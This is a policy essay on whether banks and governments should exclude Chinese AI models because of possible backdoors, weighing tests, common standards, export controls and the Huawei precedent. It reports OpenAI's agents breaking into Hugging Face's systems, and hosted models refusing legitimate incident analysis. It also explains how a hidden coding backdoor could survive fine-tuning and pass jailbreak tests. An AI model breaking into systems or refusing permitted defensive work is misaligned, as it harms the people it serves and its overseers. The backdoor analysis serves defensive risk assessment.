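The White House has considered more measures against Chinese AI models than it has taken. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) lists ideas that officials floated in the summer, including emergency powers over transactions and warning letters from financial regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July over the alleged copying of American models, not over backdoors. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer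 over the copying allegations by mid-October. New rules in November restricted China's remote access to American chips, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026), but did not restrict the use of Chinese models. The disclosure plan would make companies name the Chinese models they use on their websites. Reuters describes it as an attempt to discourage the use of these models without a ban that could anger industry or Beijing.

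Other governments acted first against DeepSeek's app and online service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use its products. Australia removed DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the same month and allowed them again in April. These measures were largely a response to the risk of data reaching China, which a bank avoids if it runs the weights on its own isolated machines. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based, and doesn't ban models by country.

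### Trust in place of proof

Booz Allen Hamilton wants the United States to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure, which includes banking. It advises other companies not to use such models for sensitive coding without independent testing, contractual controls and continuous monitoring.

Its stated principle is that nobody should deploy models "that cannot be proven trustworthy". Taken literally, this would exclude every model, including Claude, because no test can prove that a backdoor is absent. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, an analysis for War on the Rocks, Fedasiuk (2026) concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor.

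A better version of the argument is that if tests can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, the buyer has to rely on what it knows about the developer. An American court can order an American developer to hand over its training records, and employees who know of sabotage can go to Congress or the press. A Chinese developer could not lawfully reveal an order from China's intelligence services. These differences give an American bank, at least, good reason to think a backdoor is more likely in a Chinese model. They don't show how much more likely it is, or whether the difference matters for a particular task.

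The break-even chances in the bank example help answer the second question. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 percent for a Chinese model and 0.1 percent for an American one (both figures are invented). If both models pass a test that would expose 60 percent of backdoors, the chances fall to about 0.4 and 0.04 percent. Either model is then acceptable for payment code, where the break-even chance was 2.5 percent, but only the American model is acceptable for the agent in the live system, where the break-even chance was 0.07 percent.

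Origin therefore decides the matter only when the break-even chance lies between the two estimates. In practice, this happens with tasks where a backdoor could cause enormous losses and safeguards might not stop it. Even then, the calculation leaves out ordinary mistakes, so an American agent needs limits too.

A commentary by CNAS (2026) goes further than Booz Allen and urges the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. Part of its evidence is that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in a US government test. That result is a reason to worry about criminals using the model, but it doesn't show that the model would harm a bank that used it.

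### Models without a clear nationality

Fedasiuk argues that a general ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable because people can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites. A ban broad enough to work could also cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026.

This is a strong objection to a ban that applies to everyone, but a weaker one to a bank's own rule, because a bank only has to control what it uses itself. It can ask vendors which models their products are built on and refuse any with a base it doesn't trust. The good intentions of whoever fine-tuned the model don't help much, since a backdoor in the base could survive the fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen for safety, accuracy and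 neutrality. That may well have changed the model's ordinary answers, but it can't show that no trigger remains.

Origin is also a poor guide to third-party poisoning, since an outsider can plant data that an American developer collects. Fedasiuk cites the security company Protect AI, which found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Model repositories therefore need screening, but the count doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights, because a suspicious file may instead contain ordinary malware.

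Critics of exclusion can also point out that American models write insecure code. A bank that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would still need to review its code and test finished programs by attacking them. But a bank can reasonably want to avoid deliberate flaws even if it already has to deal with accidental ones.

### One standard for all models

Fedasiuk instead proposes a minimum standard for every model that American cloud companies distribute, along with labels stating where the base model was trained and where users' data goes. He would also bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers within an adversary's reach.

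He expects the standard to exclude many Chinese models in practice. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. Just Security proposes similar market access rules, with tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Regulators would repeat the tests after release and could withdraw a model that failed.

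A common standard is attractive because approval would depend on a model's measured behaviour. A Chinese developer could get its model approved by making it safer, and American developers would have to take the same tests. The rule would also be easier to defend against the charge that it protects American companies from competition.

But neither proposal includes a test for code that gets worse when the prompt names a certain user. A jailbreak test measures whether a model will comply with openly harmful requests. A model with a hidden coding backdoor could refuse all of them and pass. To test for such a backdoor, the standard would have to include paired prompts and realistic coding tasks.

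American policy moved away from a common standard in August 2026. The White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The US government can test published weights without the developer's permission, even if it can't easily get a Chinese company to take part. Its own laboratories had tested Kimi K3 only weeks earlier.

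### Leaving the choice to firms

A firm knows better than a legislator what work a model will do and which systems the model can reach. The firm would also suffer much of the loss from a bad choice. These are the best reasons to let each firm decide whether to use a model, based on the task and test results.

The industry's position is close to this. In the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Just Security quotes their call for continued access to open models "with proportionate safeguards". Airbnb runs its Chinese models through American providers, and told Reuters that it uses only a limited number of these models.

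Cost is one reason firms want the option of using Chinese models. At the prices quoted earlier, a firm using 10 billion input tokens a month would pay $1,500 a month for DeepSeek and $20,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference of $222,000 a year. A start-up might need that money to survive, whereas a large bank could pay it to avoid a risk it couldn't measure. The bank might also find a cheaper American model that meets its needs.

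Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 provides a stronger argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its staff first asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, staff then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The attacker's data and the passwords in the log never left Hugging Face. The company now advises others to have a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before an emergency.

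The incident shows that defenders sometimes need open-weight models, but it doesn't show that those models have to be Chinese. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish American ones. Nobody has reported whether these would have worked as well, and a bank that excludes Chinese models may have to accept a less capable backup. Alternatively, it could keep a Chinese model only for such emergencies, on a machine with no network connection. A backdoor might still make the model miss certain traces of an attack, so investigators would have to check its conclusions against the log.

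Leaving everything to firms is a particular problem in banking because each bank would consider only its own losses, not the damage to customers and other banks when many payment systems fail together. If 100 banks used the same model for payment software, one trigger could affect all of them on the same day. Supervisors could find out how concentrated the risk is by asking banks which models write their payment code. They could also set a minimum level of testing, which would help small banks that can't afford to design their own tests.

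It is therefore sensible for banks to share a minimum standard, and for each bank to decide task by task what to require beyond it. A bank should let a model's origin decide only for tasks where a backdoor could cause very large losses before anyone could stop it.

### Who profits from each answer

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 that companies adopting Chinese models should consider safety and security. "We think you want to be on more Western models on the cyber front," she said, according to Bloomberg. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the remark and disputed it in *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026).

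ECO's *CFO da OpenAI alerta para riscos de cibersegurança dos modelos de IA* (2026), a Portuguese report of the same talk, gives more of Friar's reasoning. She said that Chinese models perform very well in cybersecurity and that open weights put them in the hands of people with malicious intentions. That may be true, but those people can attack a bank whichever model the bank uses, so her warning is no reason for the bank to buy from OpenAI.

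OpenAI competes with the Chinese models that Friar warned customers about. Five weeks before that warning, she told investors that OpenAI's low-cost Luna model was cheaper than GLM-5.3 run through a cloud provider, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Yet OpenAI also joined the industry letter opposing restrictions on Chinese models.

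Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from training on American models' answers. It also favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security argues that Anthropic's approach would remove its main open-weight competitors. Lawfare relays a claim, made to Axios by a single anonymous source, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration every three to five months to ban open weights.

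Supporters of open weights have interests too. Jensen Huang defended them as head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models and builds some of its own models on Qwen. Global Times quotes an expert saying that deployment, data isolation and access permissions matter more than where a developer is based. The point is reasonable, although the newspaper belongs to a state whose companies would benefit if banks accepted it. Booz Allen sells the kind of testing it recommends. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but a bank should give more weight to published tests than to a supplier's advice about its rivals.

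### China's own controls

China's approval rule for public AI services keeps the leading American models out, and Booz Allen argues that an American block on Chinese models would therefore be "symmetric". That argument concerns fairness in trade and has no bearing on whether code from Chinese models is safe. The two rules would also differ in scope, because China's applies to public services, while Booz Allen's would cover a coding tool that only a bank's staff use.

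China may soon restrict the supply of its models as well. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
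- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top 10 on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount of computing. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't name a ranking and a model could qualify on a single measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower scope, covering only models that were trained on data important to China's security or economy and also meet one of the thresholds it lists.

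The draft does not cover weights that are already public, so a bank could keep using a model it had downloaded, but it might not get the next version. The government promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, and the draft's effect will depend on how freely officials grant them. Consultation ran until 15 November, but developers had to start registering exports of the listed technologies as soon as the ministries announced the draft.

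Early signs suggest that some Chinese developers may be starting to restrict their models. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen without weights. They give no explanation from Alibaba, which could have commercial reasons to sell access instead of giving the model away. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. That should make the models less useful to criminals, but it may also make them less useful to defenders who need help analysing an attack.

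According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft controls would not cover access through websites and online interfaces. They could therefore push foreign firms towards using Chinese models on the developers' servers, which is riskier than self-hosting.

Firms can also lose access to American models. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the government lifted the controls only at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A bank that had built a service on either model would have needed a replacement immediately.

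### What the Huawei and ZTE removal teaches

Booz Allen compares Chinese models to the telephone equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. Congress ordered its removal in 2020 and at first provided $1.9 billion, then covered the shortfall of about $3 billion in December 2024. Booz Allen says the removal is still going on in 2026. The law firm Freshfields sees the ban on DeepSeek in defence contracts as a continuation of the approach Congress took to Huawei in 2019.

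The programme shows that removing a supplier becomes slow and expensive once many firms depend on it. A bank can apply this lesson without a ban by keeping a model inventory and an exit plan.

The US government excluded the equipment mainly because of the companies' ties to the Chinese state and the laws they operate under. It never published technical proof of a planted backdoor in an American network. The programme is a precedent for acting on distrust, but it doesn't show whether the distrust was correct or what the equipment would have done. It also doesn't show that Chinese models contain backdoors.

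It is also a poor guide to cost. A carrier has to send crews to its masts to replace radios, while a bank can switch its coding assistant to another model by changing the settings and repeating its tests. Booz Allen claims that reversing American reliance on Chinese models now would be "orders of magnitude cheaper" than repairing the damage later, but gives no estimate of either cost. A bank's main expense would probably be dealing with the code a distrusted model had already written, which would remain in its programs after the switch.
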